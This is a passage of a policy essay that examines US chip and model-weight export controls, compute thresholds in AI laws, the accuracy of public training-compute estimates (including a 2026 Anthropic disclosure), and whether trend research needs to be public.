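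The AI Diffusion Framework was also the first American export control on model weights. Exporters needed a licence for the weights of any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS chose a compute threshold because it considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold.

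Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. BIS followed its general practice of not licensing published material, and cited a 2024 report on open-weight models by another part of the Commerce Department. Developers could then have needed a licence to export a closed model weaker than one already free on the internet. To prevent this, the regulation, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces, also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced open-weight model. If someone released an open-weight model as capable as a typical model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for closed models would rise to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

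This was a sensible idea, but it made the rule much harder to apply. An official would have had to rank models by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" and then estimate how much compute was needed to reach the capability of the best open one. Trend researchers do both. In October 2025, nine months after BIS wrote this provision and five months after it gave up the Framework, Epoch released a capabilities index that combines more than three dozen benchmarks.

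The rising threshold would also have made the control narrower than it looked. The number of models needing a licence would have been smaller than the number Kumar and Manning forecast above 10^26 FLOP, because the Framework exempted models weaker than the best open model. In August 2026, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* reported a British government institute's finding that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the lag is similar in other areas, the licence requirement would have applied to roughly the last six months of progress by closed developers.

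### The country allocations

For chips, the Framework divided the world into three groups. Companies in 18 allied countries could buy almost freely. China and the other countries under an American arms embargo remained under a presumption of denial, so BIS would normally refuse a licence. Every other country received an allocation of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) equated this to 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 for a government that signed an agreement with the United States on export controls and security.

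Buyers could also get chips outside the national allocation. Small orders needed no licence, and a company that met strict security conditions could apply for its own allowance. The following table converts these limits into H100s and shows how long that many chips would take to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, if they were all in one cluster and each worked at the rate that Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 implies.

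| Limit | TPP | H100s | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 3.3 years |
| Country allocation, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 | 41 days |
| Country allocation with an agreement | 1,580 million | 100,000 | 21 days |
| Approved company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 52 days |
| Approved company, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 6 days |

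BIS wrote that the country allocations would let buyers develop any model "short of the frontier". In January 2025 it was doubtful that the allocations would keep buyers below the frontier, because no developer had yet released a model above 10^26 FLOP and 50,000 chips could have trained one in six weeks. The limit would have become tighter as the largest training runs grew, so BIS was relying on a forecast of training compute. If those runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4 onwards, a frontier run in mid-2027 would take the same 50,000 chips 14 years. With much slower growth, buyers with that many chips could have stayed close to the frontier throughout.

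It also forecast growth in the allowance for approved companies, which rises eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027, or 2.8-fold a year. The country allocation stays fixed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s sold. A country's 50,000 chips would therefore have fallen from about 0.75% of the total to 0.25% in that year. OpenAI had access to about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later.

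Counting chips against the limits was much easier than choosing the limits, and it did not require public estimates. BIS would have added up the TPP on its own licences, starting from 2025 and ignoring chips already in the country. Approved companies would have reported their installed chips twice a year.

### Where the numbers came from, and why the rule was dropped

In its rationale for the Framework, BIS states that leading developers increase the scale of their training by several multiples each year and plan to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade. Both statements agree with Epoch's figures, but BIS gives no source for either. The reports it names there are government documents, such as an intelligence assessment and a Homeland Security study of chemical and biological risks. To support its concern that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries elsewhere,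 BIS cites "credible open-source reporting" without identifying any.

The officials' stated reasons don't show that they relied on trend research. BIS describes a year of consultation with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, the intelligence agencies and technical experts, and some of those people very probably knew the public estimates. An eightfold increase over two years must have come from some projection, but officials with access to intelligence and Nvidia's sales figures had other ways to make one.

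The most relevant public studies appeared three months later. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave each country's share of the computing power in a large public dataset, and suggested that policymakers use the figures to assess national competitiveness. Kumar and Manning published their forecast the same month, and noted that BIS could raise or lower the weights threshold. These studies could still have influenced a revised rule, because BIS was accepting comments until 15 May 2025, the day companies had to begin complying.

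On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the Framework instead of revising it. The Commerce Department said the rule burdened American companies and harmed relations with the dozens of countries it had placed in a second tier. Critics had already made the diplomatic argument. A paper by CSIS (2025), another Washington think tank, called the rule "a technocratic tour de force" and predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would bitterly resent their treatment. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

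The Framework needed trend research more than any other American chip control did, but better research could not have fixed either of the problems that made it fail. A better forecast might have produced a better allocation for Poland, but Poland objected to having an allocation at all.

### The narrower rules since then

BIS replaced the Framework with guidance for exporters. According to the law-firm note *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, one warning sign in the guidance is a data centre with enough infrastructure for more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. That is about 9,000 H100 equivalents, using the ratio of chips to power in Epoch's estimate for OpenAI. Epoch's figures help to explain why 10 megawatts might matter, but an exporter checks whether a data centre passes that threshold by asking the customer about the building.

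In January 2026 the government loosened its policy on chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must show that the total TPP of the chips it sends will be no more than half that of the chips it ships to US customers, and must name certain remote users. The exporter gives BIS these figures from its own sales records. Epoch's public estimates of chip sales, which began that month, could help outsiders judge whether the limit is generous.

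A more serious lack of information came to light in May 2026. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they take delivery. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS had to restate this because its decision not to enforce the Framework had left doubt about the older requirement. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had gone to such companies in the intervening year. Epoch's sales totals can't answer this, because a worldwide total doesn't distinguish a chip sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia from one sold to a Malaysian bank. The totals also include smuggled chips, which the manufacturer counts as sold, but don't show where those chips are.

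The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented computing power. Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing any. According to Morrison Foerster's note on the rule, chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power now require a licence. Trend researchers can help decide how much is significant by estimating what a developer could train with a given number of rented chips. The customers' names are in the data-centre operator's accounts.

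Congress has taken up the same problem. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. *The Washington Sun* reports that in early December 2026 legislators were still considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill. Epoch reports that in 2025 it briefed members of Congress at a conference and spoke to congressional staff. Analysts at the Institute for Progress and the Centre for the Governance of AI, two organisations that work on AI policy, told Epoch that they cite it more than almost anyone else. Epoch's data could plausibly influence legislation through these contacts, but they are not evidence that a legislator wrote a provision differently because of the data.

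In Germany, comparisons between countries reached officials more directly. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German policy organisation, told Epoch that a report on the country's compute strategy had relied heavily on Epoch's database of chip clusters and had informed conversations with senior policymakers. However, the report's advice was about building capacity, not restricting exports.

### Whether the controls work

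*Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the American share of the computing power in its dataset at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Supporters of the controls would hope to see a gap this large, but it is much harder to tell how much of it the controls caused. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, the first controls came in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. The restrictions on Chinese buyers and the boom in American spending therefore began at almost the same time, and either could have produced much of the gap. To separate their effects, researchers would have to know what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

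The next difficulty is that a large gap in compute can mean a small gap in time. Suppose that two countries' largest training runs differ by the same factor of five as their totals, that both grow 4.5-fold a year, and that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Together, the growth and the better algorithms multiply what a developer can do by 13.5 a year. The country that is behind then reaches the leader's present capability after:

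t = ln(5) / ln(4.5 × 3) ≈ 0.62 years

That is a lag of a little over seven months. If stricter controls doubled the compute gap to ten to one, they would add only about three months. These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions: if training runs stopped growing on both sides and only algorithms improved, the lag would be about 18 months, and doubling the gap would add nearly eight. Controls that also slowed the growth of Chinese compute would lengthen the delay every year. Still, the simple estimate is close to the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities, and the best open models are now mostly Chinese.

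On this view, the controls give governments time, and their value depends on how governments use it. Pilz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that those who invest most in compute tend to find new capabilities first, and that dangerous capabilities will become widely available as efficiency improves. They advise governments to use the time before then to develop defences. Some evidence suggests that access to chips still matters a good deal to Chinese developers. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented foreign chips.

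Export controls would do more if they also slowed the invention of better algorithms, which they might because researchers need chips for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how large this effect could be. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants strong limits on AI development. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining (the main phase of training) used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then estimated how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute.

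About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible under a cap on total operations set at the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 operations and ran on a single machine with eight older chips. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations. These were mostly more efficient ways of doing the same calculation. Researchers can check them without training a full model, although some need a lot of hardware for a short time.

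Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough chips for this kind of research. The conclusion seems right for the innovations he studied, but his estimates of the compute they required could be too low or too high. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and often the later tests at full scale, so an innovation may have taken much more compute than he estimates. But researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully, and so could need less. He also had no access to unpublished methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google, and he left out post-training, where much recent progress has occurred.

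These experiments are also using more compute. Among innovations that needed a substantial number of operations, the number needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median experiment in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s, and a strict cap on compute would start to limit such research. Very few export controls are that strict, because a country with hundreds of thousands of chips can easily spare a thousand for research. An innovation that takes little compute to discover is also still worth more to someone with a large cluster to use it on. Barnett's result therefore weakens one argument for the controls but mostly doesn't affect the main one, which is about the scale of training and deployment.

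### The same figures on both sides

Barnett took the threefold annual gain in efficiency and the compute of the GPT models from research by Epoch and its collaborators. The CSIS paper against the Framework cites Epoch's figure for the growth of training compute, and Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, which wants tighter controls, says he probably cites Epoch more than any other organisation. Supporters of controls can argue from the growth rate that limiting a rival's chips will soon leave it far behind, while critics of the Framework can argue that a fixed allocation will soon do the same to a friendly country, which may then look to Huawei for chips. CSIS thought that Huawei was one or two generations behind Nvidia and could not replace it in the short term, and worried more about how second-tier countries would respond in the long run.

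Epoch AI writes that it may point out the consequences of a rule but "does not make policy recommendations". However, its director, Sevilla, wrote in a Twitter thread about his beliefs on AI risk that he opposes export controls and the treatment of AI as a military technology, and that he favours distributed development. He said he was more worried about the concentration of power than about a violent takeover by AI. His opposition to export controls gives readers some reason to trust that the figures were not made to justify them. It is also awkward for anyone who counts better export controls among the benefits of publishing the figures, because the person most responsible for the data would consider such controls a drawback.

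## How accurate the public compute figures are, and what their errors do to rules

Most developers of leading models don't publish their training compute, so the figures that legislators, export officials and forecasters use are mostly outsiders' estimates. When Erben and colleagues wrote *Training Compute Thresholds*, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared details of how it divided its compute. The arithmetic behind the estimates is simple, and the errors come from the inputs.

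### Estimating a training run from outside

The parameter method is the approximation of six operations for every parameter and every token. As a model processes a token in training, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations each. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for any one token, so the formula needs the number of active parameters:

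training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model with 450 billion active parameters and 27 trillion training tokens has an estimated training compute of 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the whole model is eight times as large as its active part, an analyst who mistakenly used the total would get 5.8 × 10^26 and wrongly place the model above California's threshold. Estimating compute from parameters and tokens works well for open-weight models, because anyone can count the parameters and the developers often publish the number of tokens. For a closed model, outsiders usually have to guess both.

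The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a developer gets in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a developer runs 25,000 of them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the result is:

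25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run on 50,000 chips would use about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. California's law imposes duties on a run of that size, but not on the smaller run with 25,000 chips. The developer knows which run it carried out, but an official who knows only that the cluster had between 25,000 and 50,000 chips can't tell whether the duties apply.

Uncertainty about the other inputs matters too. Suppose the official is certain of the 25,000 chips but can only put utilisation between 30% and 50% and the length of the run between 70 and 110 days. The total could then be anything from 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, a range that includes the threshold.

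The number format can change the result by another factor of two. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same chips can perform twice the FLOP in the same time. The TPP score in the export controls corrects for this, but the compute thresholds in California and the EU count every operation equally.

Outsiders who don't have a chip count can estimate training compute from electrical power. A commenter on *my picture of the present in ai*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reasoned that each leading AI company had one to two gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025 and might use 300 megawatts for one training run. That would power about 200,000 H100s, which would complete 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation. The commenter thought this was a reasonable figure for Anthropic's model Mythos. The calculation is sound,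 but the 300 megawatts, the number format, the utilisation and the three months are all assumptions.

Company accounts can mislead in the same direction. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with most of that going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. At Grok 4's price per operation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 1% of that total. An outsider who assumed that a tenth of the total went into one model would have estimated its training compute at about 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

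Two analysts can also disagree because they count different things. Epoch AI counts the compute used for pre-training and post-training, but not for other purposes, such as running one model to write training data for another. The EU's AI Act includes the compute used to generate this synthetic data, while Biden's order left it out. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model that relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, generating it took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. At the same ratio, a model that Epoch puts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be above 10^25 by the EU's count.

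### The federal bill and the disclosure of December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people in Washington were arguing about a draft federal bill that treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks called it "Anthropic-written". In a post of 17 October, he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he attacked the bill again, comparing its threshold with roughly 10^27 FLOP for leading models, EconoTimes reports.

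That was a fair reading of the public estimates. The LessWrong estimate for Mythos was slightly above 10^27. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model, was half of 10^27, and another year of fivefold growth would have taken the largest runs well past that level.

On 4 December two of Anthropic's co-founders disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish announced this on Twitter, and Kaplan included it in the post that also gave the company's pretraining loss. McCandlish also clarified that the figure included post-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread that began the next day, quotes the statement that in many cases the models "used considerably less". Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress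 had dominated recent capability growth.

McCandlish wrote that the disclosure hurt Anthropic but that the information was too important to withhold. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had given a similar reason in November for publishing his company's loss figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. Both men evidently thought rivals could learn something useful from such numbers.

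Anthropic had corrected an outside guess before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a note by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. Anthropic had told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, $30 million pays for about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger, which gave outsiders good reason to guess high for 2026.

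### How one estimator revised his figures

Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed estimates of training runs on LessWrong, replied in backslashN's thread with a revision of his own. He had put Anthropic's Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, based partly on what Anthropic charges to use the models. An analyst can estimate a model's size from its price by assuming a profit margin and an efficiency for the chips that run it. Nesov had assumed that those chips achieve 60% to 70% of their theoretical performance. He now thinks 40% is more likely, which implies a smaller model at the same price.

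The next table gives his old and new figures. The two rows for training compute are calculated from those figures using the formulas above, assuming 90 days at 40% utilisation for the hardware method.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute, parameter method | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
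| H100s, or their equivalent | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training compute, hardware method | 3.1 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^25 |

The two methods agree closely in both columns, although the left-hand column is probably wrong by a factor of four. Outsiders who don't know the inputs tend to choose values that fit together, so they learn very little from agreement between the methods, but a regulator can learn more. Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to make developers report their compute by both methods, because a large difference could be a sign of misreporting. They also suggested investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Both checks work better with a developer's records than with guesses, because a developer who wants to understate a run then has to falsify the chip logs and the model's specifications consistently.

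Nesov noted that the disclosure covers only most of the year's models. He thinks that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0 used less. He also lowered his forecast for Anthropic's next very large run from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, again a factor of four, so the growth he expects from one run to the next has hardly changed. When every estimate is too high by the same factor, the growth rate is still correct. Someone planning for electricity demand over ten years can tolerate such an error, but it can make models appear to cross a fixed compute threshold when they haven't.

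### What the correction means for the thresholds

Based on the disclosure, raising the bill's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would exempt most of the 2026 Claude models. A model just under 10^26 FLOP is less than ten times above the bill's 10^25 threshold. Sacks had supposed that leading models were a hundred times above it, at 10^27 FLOP, in which case the higher threshold would still easily cover all of them.

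His worry about smaller firms doesn't depend on the 10^27 figure, because ten million dollars will pay for a run of 10^25 FLOP however much Anthropic spends. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will be above that level by the end of 2026. If the estimates behind the forecast were too high, it may now be too high as well, but the number of such models will still rise.

Anthropic had something to gain from these figures. They support the low threshold in a bill that it reportedly wrote, and looking efficient helps a company that is preparing to sell shares. Neither is a reason to think the figures are false, but legislators had been debating the threshold for weeks without information that Anthropic had all along.

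The correction affects Erben and colleagues' advice to raise the EU AI Act's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The advice was sensible given the estimates available in 2025, but by Anthropic's figures the higher threshold would have removed several frontier models of 2026 from the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission would have had to designate them one by one.

California's threshold is already 10^26, so most of the year's Claude models fall below it and the law does not require transparency reports for them. Anthropic is still covered if any of its models is above the threshold, as Nesov thinks some are. Less than a month before the disclosure, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues listed which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make. The Department of Technology can address this in its first report on the law's definitions.

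The correction also affects proposals for international agreements. backslashN called it "really bad news" for plans that depend on monitoring large clusters. One of these, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms because it assumes inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners believed, smaller clusters could use those algorithms too. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

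Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods need a third as much compute, a secret project would need 10^26 FLOP to match it. By the hardware method, that is about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. A building that housed them would be conspicuous, but the chips would be about 0.16% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch estimates chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

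### When the count is right and the model is still misjudged

Developers can correct a wrong compute estimate by publishing the true number, as Anthropic did. But even the true number will not help much if compute is no longer a good proxy for capability.

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker raised this problem in 2024, when she criticised the American order and the European Act for using a fixed total of operations to sort models into levels of risk. In 2025, writers at Epoch AI and at a Google DeepMind policy newsletter gave a more detailed account. They explain that when the EU drafted its Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training compute fairly reliably produced a more capable model. Since then, developers have found several ways to gain capability that the total number of operations understates or misses.

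The most important example is reasoning training, a form of post-training in which a model learns to work through a problem at length before answering. The version of OpenAI's o1 that spends longest on each problem scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. The writers believe, but are not certain, that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute. If they are right, a regulator who compared only total training compute would have seen almost no difference between the two models. DeepSeek published enough about R1-Zero to make the effect clearer. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reasoning training that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

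*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's scores for several models on its internal version of Epoch's capabilities index. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3. A rule based mainly on pretraining could have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable o3.

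The writers reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, reasoning training that used a tenth as much compute as pre-training would match it within five months. They expected the sum of the two to become a steadily worse guide to capability, as long as an operation of reasoning training kept producing more capability than one of pre-training. Such growth can't continue for long, because the developer would run out of chips. The December disclosure suggests that it slowed, since most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under 10^26 operations with post-training included.

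Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", creates a different problem. The student learns far more per operation than it would from ordinary text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute, and Meta used the method for the smaller Llama 4 models. Current rules typically count only the student's own run, so a student can fall below a threshold that its teacher exceeds. Counting the teacher's training as well would prevent this, but it would also put every small model that learned from a very large one over the threshold, including many harmless ones.

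Synthetic data raises the same question of where to stop counting. The EU's count includes the operations that generate the data, but developers now use models for much more than writing text. To train Kimi K2, the Chinese developer Moonshot used models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also train reward models, which judge another model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" of this kind with much of their gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Rules that add up a model's pre-training and post-training compute leave out the compute used to build such a verifier.

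Erben and colleagues proposed counting by default all computation that directly contributes to changing a released model's parameters, with exceptions allowed under clear criteria. They warned that every such definition gives developers a reason to design around it.

Training compute, however broadly defined, cannot include the tools a model receives after training. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to files, databases and other software, which makes it much better at programming without further training. OpenAI's o3 also scores much higher with tools than without. A regulator can discover these gains only by testing the product.

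Ordinary algorithmic progress looks easier to deal with. The Epoch and DeepMind writers say that if it were the only problem, regulators could handle it by updating the threshold from time to time. That works if all developers improve at about the same pace. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a case where they did not. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, matched the text prediction of DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. The saving was 48-fold on private computer code and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. It then trained a model ten times larger, for about $4 million, which predicted text better than any open base model.

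Magic gives the smaller run as about half of GPT-3's pre-training compute, which puts the larger one somewhat above 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold in the federal bill. This could reassure Sacks, since the bill would not cover a start-up this efficient. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants the threshold to cover capable models. Lowering the threshold by a factor of fifty to allow for Magic's methods would also cover a great many weaker models from other developers. Although predicting text well is only part of what makes a finished model capable, it is the purpose of pre-training.

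### What is left of compute as a measure

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan argued that training compute was no longer enough to indicate what a model can do. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a developer's total compute is much larger than the amount used in any one training run. The developer needs the rest for synthetic data, teacher models and the experiments that produce better methods. Anthropic spent billions of dollars on research compute in six months, which clearly marks it as a frontier developer even though many of its final training runs were modest.

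This favours rules that apply to companies over rules that apply to single models. The Epoch AI and DeepMind researchers mention that option, as well as better compute metrics and more testing of finished models. They still think training compute is useful as a first filter.

They also expected frontier capabilities to keep appearing where developers spend the most compute. That is less certain after December. If Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is right, some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, a model from the year before.

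### Who found the errors

A critic can use the December disclosure against the third premise of the defence, that the data are accurate enough for governments to use. The public estimates for Anthropic, a leading developer, were too high, and the error occurred near the threshold that California and several other states use. Trend researchers didn't find the mistake. It came to light because Anthropic decided to publish, and otherwise Congress might have kept comparing its threshold with 10^27. The correction Mollick received in 2025 should probably have made estimators more cautious about Anthropic.

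The critic's case is weaker on the proxy problem, because trend researchers did much to identify it. Showing that capability was rising faster than training compute required data on both over time, and the public data came largely from Epoch AI. Epoch then helped publish an article explaining why its best-known measure was becoming less informative and stating that its estimates leave out the same things as the regulations. Anthropic's comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 used a version of Epoch's index. A regulator who had followed this work would have known by 2025 that a compute threshold should be paired with capability tests.

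Identifying a measure's weakness doesn't make the measure reliable again, though. If legislators decide to regulate companies by revenue or total spending, and models by test results, they will have less use for estimates of the compute used in single training runs. They would still want the benchmark data and the figures on who owns the chips. The case for publishing would then have to rest more on those, and less on the compute totals that first made Epoch known.

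Under current rules, an error as large as Nesov's would not change Grok 4's legal status, but it would move a model estimated at 3 × 10^26 FLOP across California's threshold. An official can reasonably use public estimates to choose which developers to question, but only a developer's own records can show whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

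## Whether planning needs public research or could use other sources

Near a compute threshold, a regulator needs the developer's own records, but many planners have an easier question. A grid operator wants to know roughly how much electricity AI will use in eight years, and a finance ministry wants to know whether a national computing centre will be obsolete by the time it opens. A growth rate and some idea of its error are often enough for them, so trend research should suit planning better than threshold-setting. The fourth premise of the defence is that this research has to be public, but planners can get a rough growth rate from several places.

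### Who plans from the figures

Electricity planners have the clearest need, because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy policy, projected in its April 2025 report *Energy and AI* that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024. Epoch AI counts the report among the notable publications that mentioned its work that year. A mention doesn't show that Epoch's data affected the projection, let alone any government's plans.

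EPRI, a research institute funded by electricity companies, commissioned Epoch to estimate the power demand of AI training. Epoch estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one. That range is too wide for deciding how many power lines to build, but it could still be useful to a utility that had been expecting data centres of 200 megawatts.

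Utilities also have their own information, since developers must apply for a power connection. But developers often apply to several utilities before they choose a site, so adding up the applications exaggerates demand. Epoch tracks construction through satellite images and permits, which can help utilities tell real projects from speculative ones.

In the other government cases, researchers had contact with officials, but none shows that a decision changed. The German compute-strategy report led to conversations with policymakers. Members of Congress, their staff and the British government's AI directorate received briefings. A Californian committee used compute projections from the *International AI Safety Report* as background. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the British government, and the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose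 models, paid Epoch AI for consultations. Since they paid for the advice, both offices presumably expected to use it. But Epoch doesn't describe what they did with it, and a paid consultation is a private service, so these two cases support the first premise of the defence more than the fourth.

The clearest reports that this research is used in decisions come from outside government. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages AI governance grants at the foundation Coefficient Giving, told Epoch that its reports often supply values for an analysis of when advanced AI will arrive. That question is central to how the foundation chooses grants. Rohin Shah works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that governments want to plan for. He said that a method for combining benchmark scores, which Epoch and DeepMind developed together, supports many kinds of decisions about internal models.

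Planners rarely write down what they would have done without a particular dataset, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence against the research. But its defenders can't yet credit a specific power line, budget or staffing plan to public trend data.

### Reports to a government in confidence

Biden's 2023 order came closest to replacing public estimates with private ones. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, including its location. A cluster of that size has about 100,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision. In September 2024 the department proposed to collect reports every quarter and to ask about activities planned for the next six months. Outsiders can't match that advance information because they usually learn about a training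 run when the developer releases the model.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government inspect company records. The law also makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential business information without authorization. Officials could therefore have checked the figures, and investors would have learned almost nothing.

But the reports would have covered only companies within American jurisdiction, so officials would still have needed another source for a model like Huawei's Pangu Ultra. The duty to report also depended on a presidential order, and it ended when Trump revoked that order, before the department had finished its rule. Epoch's dataset continued after the revocation.

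The EU's version is more durable because it is set by statute. Developers of general-purpose models must document their training compute and training time, and give the AI Office these records on request. The Commission must protect trade secrets, but must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk. Officials in EU countries such as Estonia benefit from this system through the Commission, but officials in countries outside the EU, such as Chile or Kenya, do not.

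### Briefings and official statistics

Researchers could instead brief many governments privately and publish nothing. A few ministries could easily share the cost of a group the size of Epoch AI, which spent $5 million in 2025 and had 21 full-time staff.

Epoch's consulting clients in 2025 included two investment firms as well as the two public bodies. If Epoch stopped publishing and relied on income from clients, investors who could pay would still get the data, but a small country's energy ministry would probably lose access. Critics can answer that Epoch needn't sell to investors, but donors or governments would then have to replace the income from those sales.

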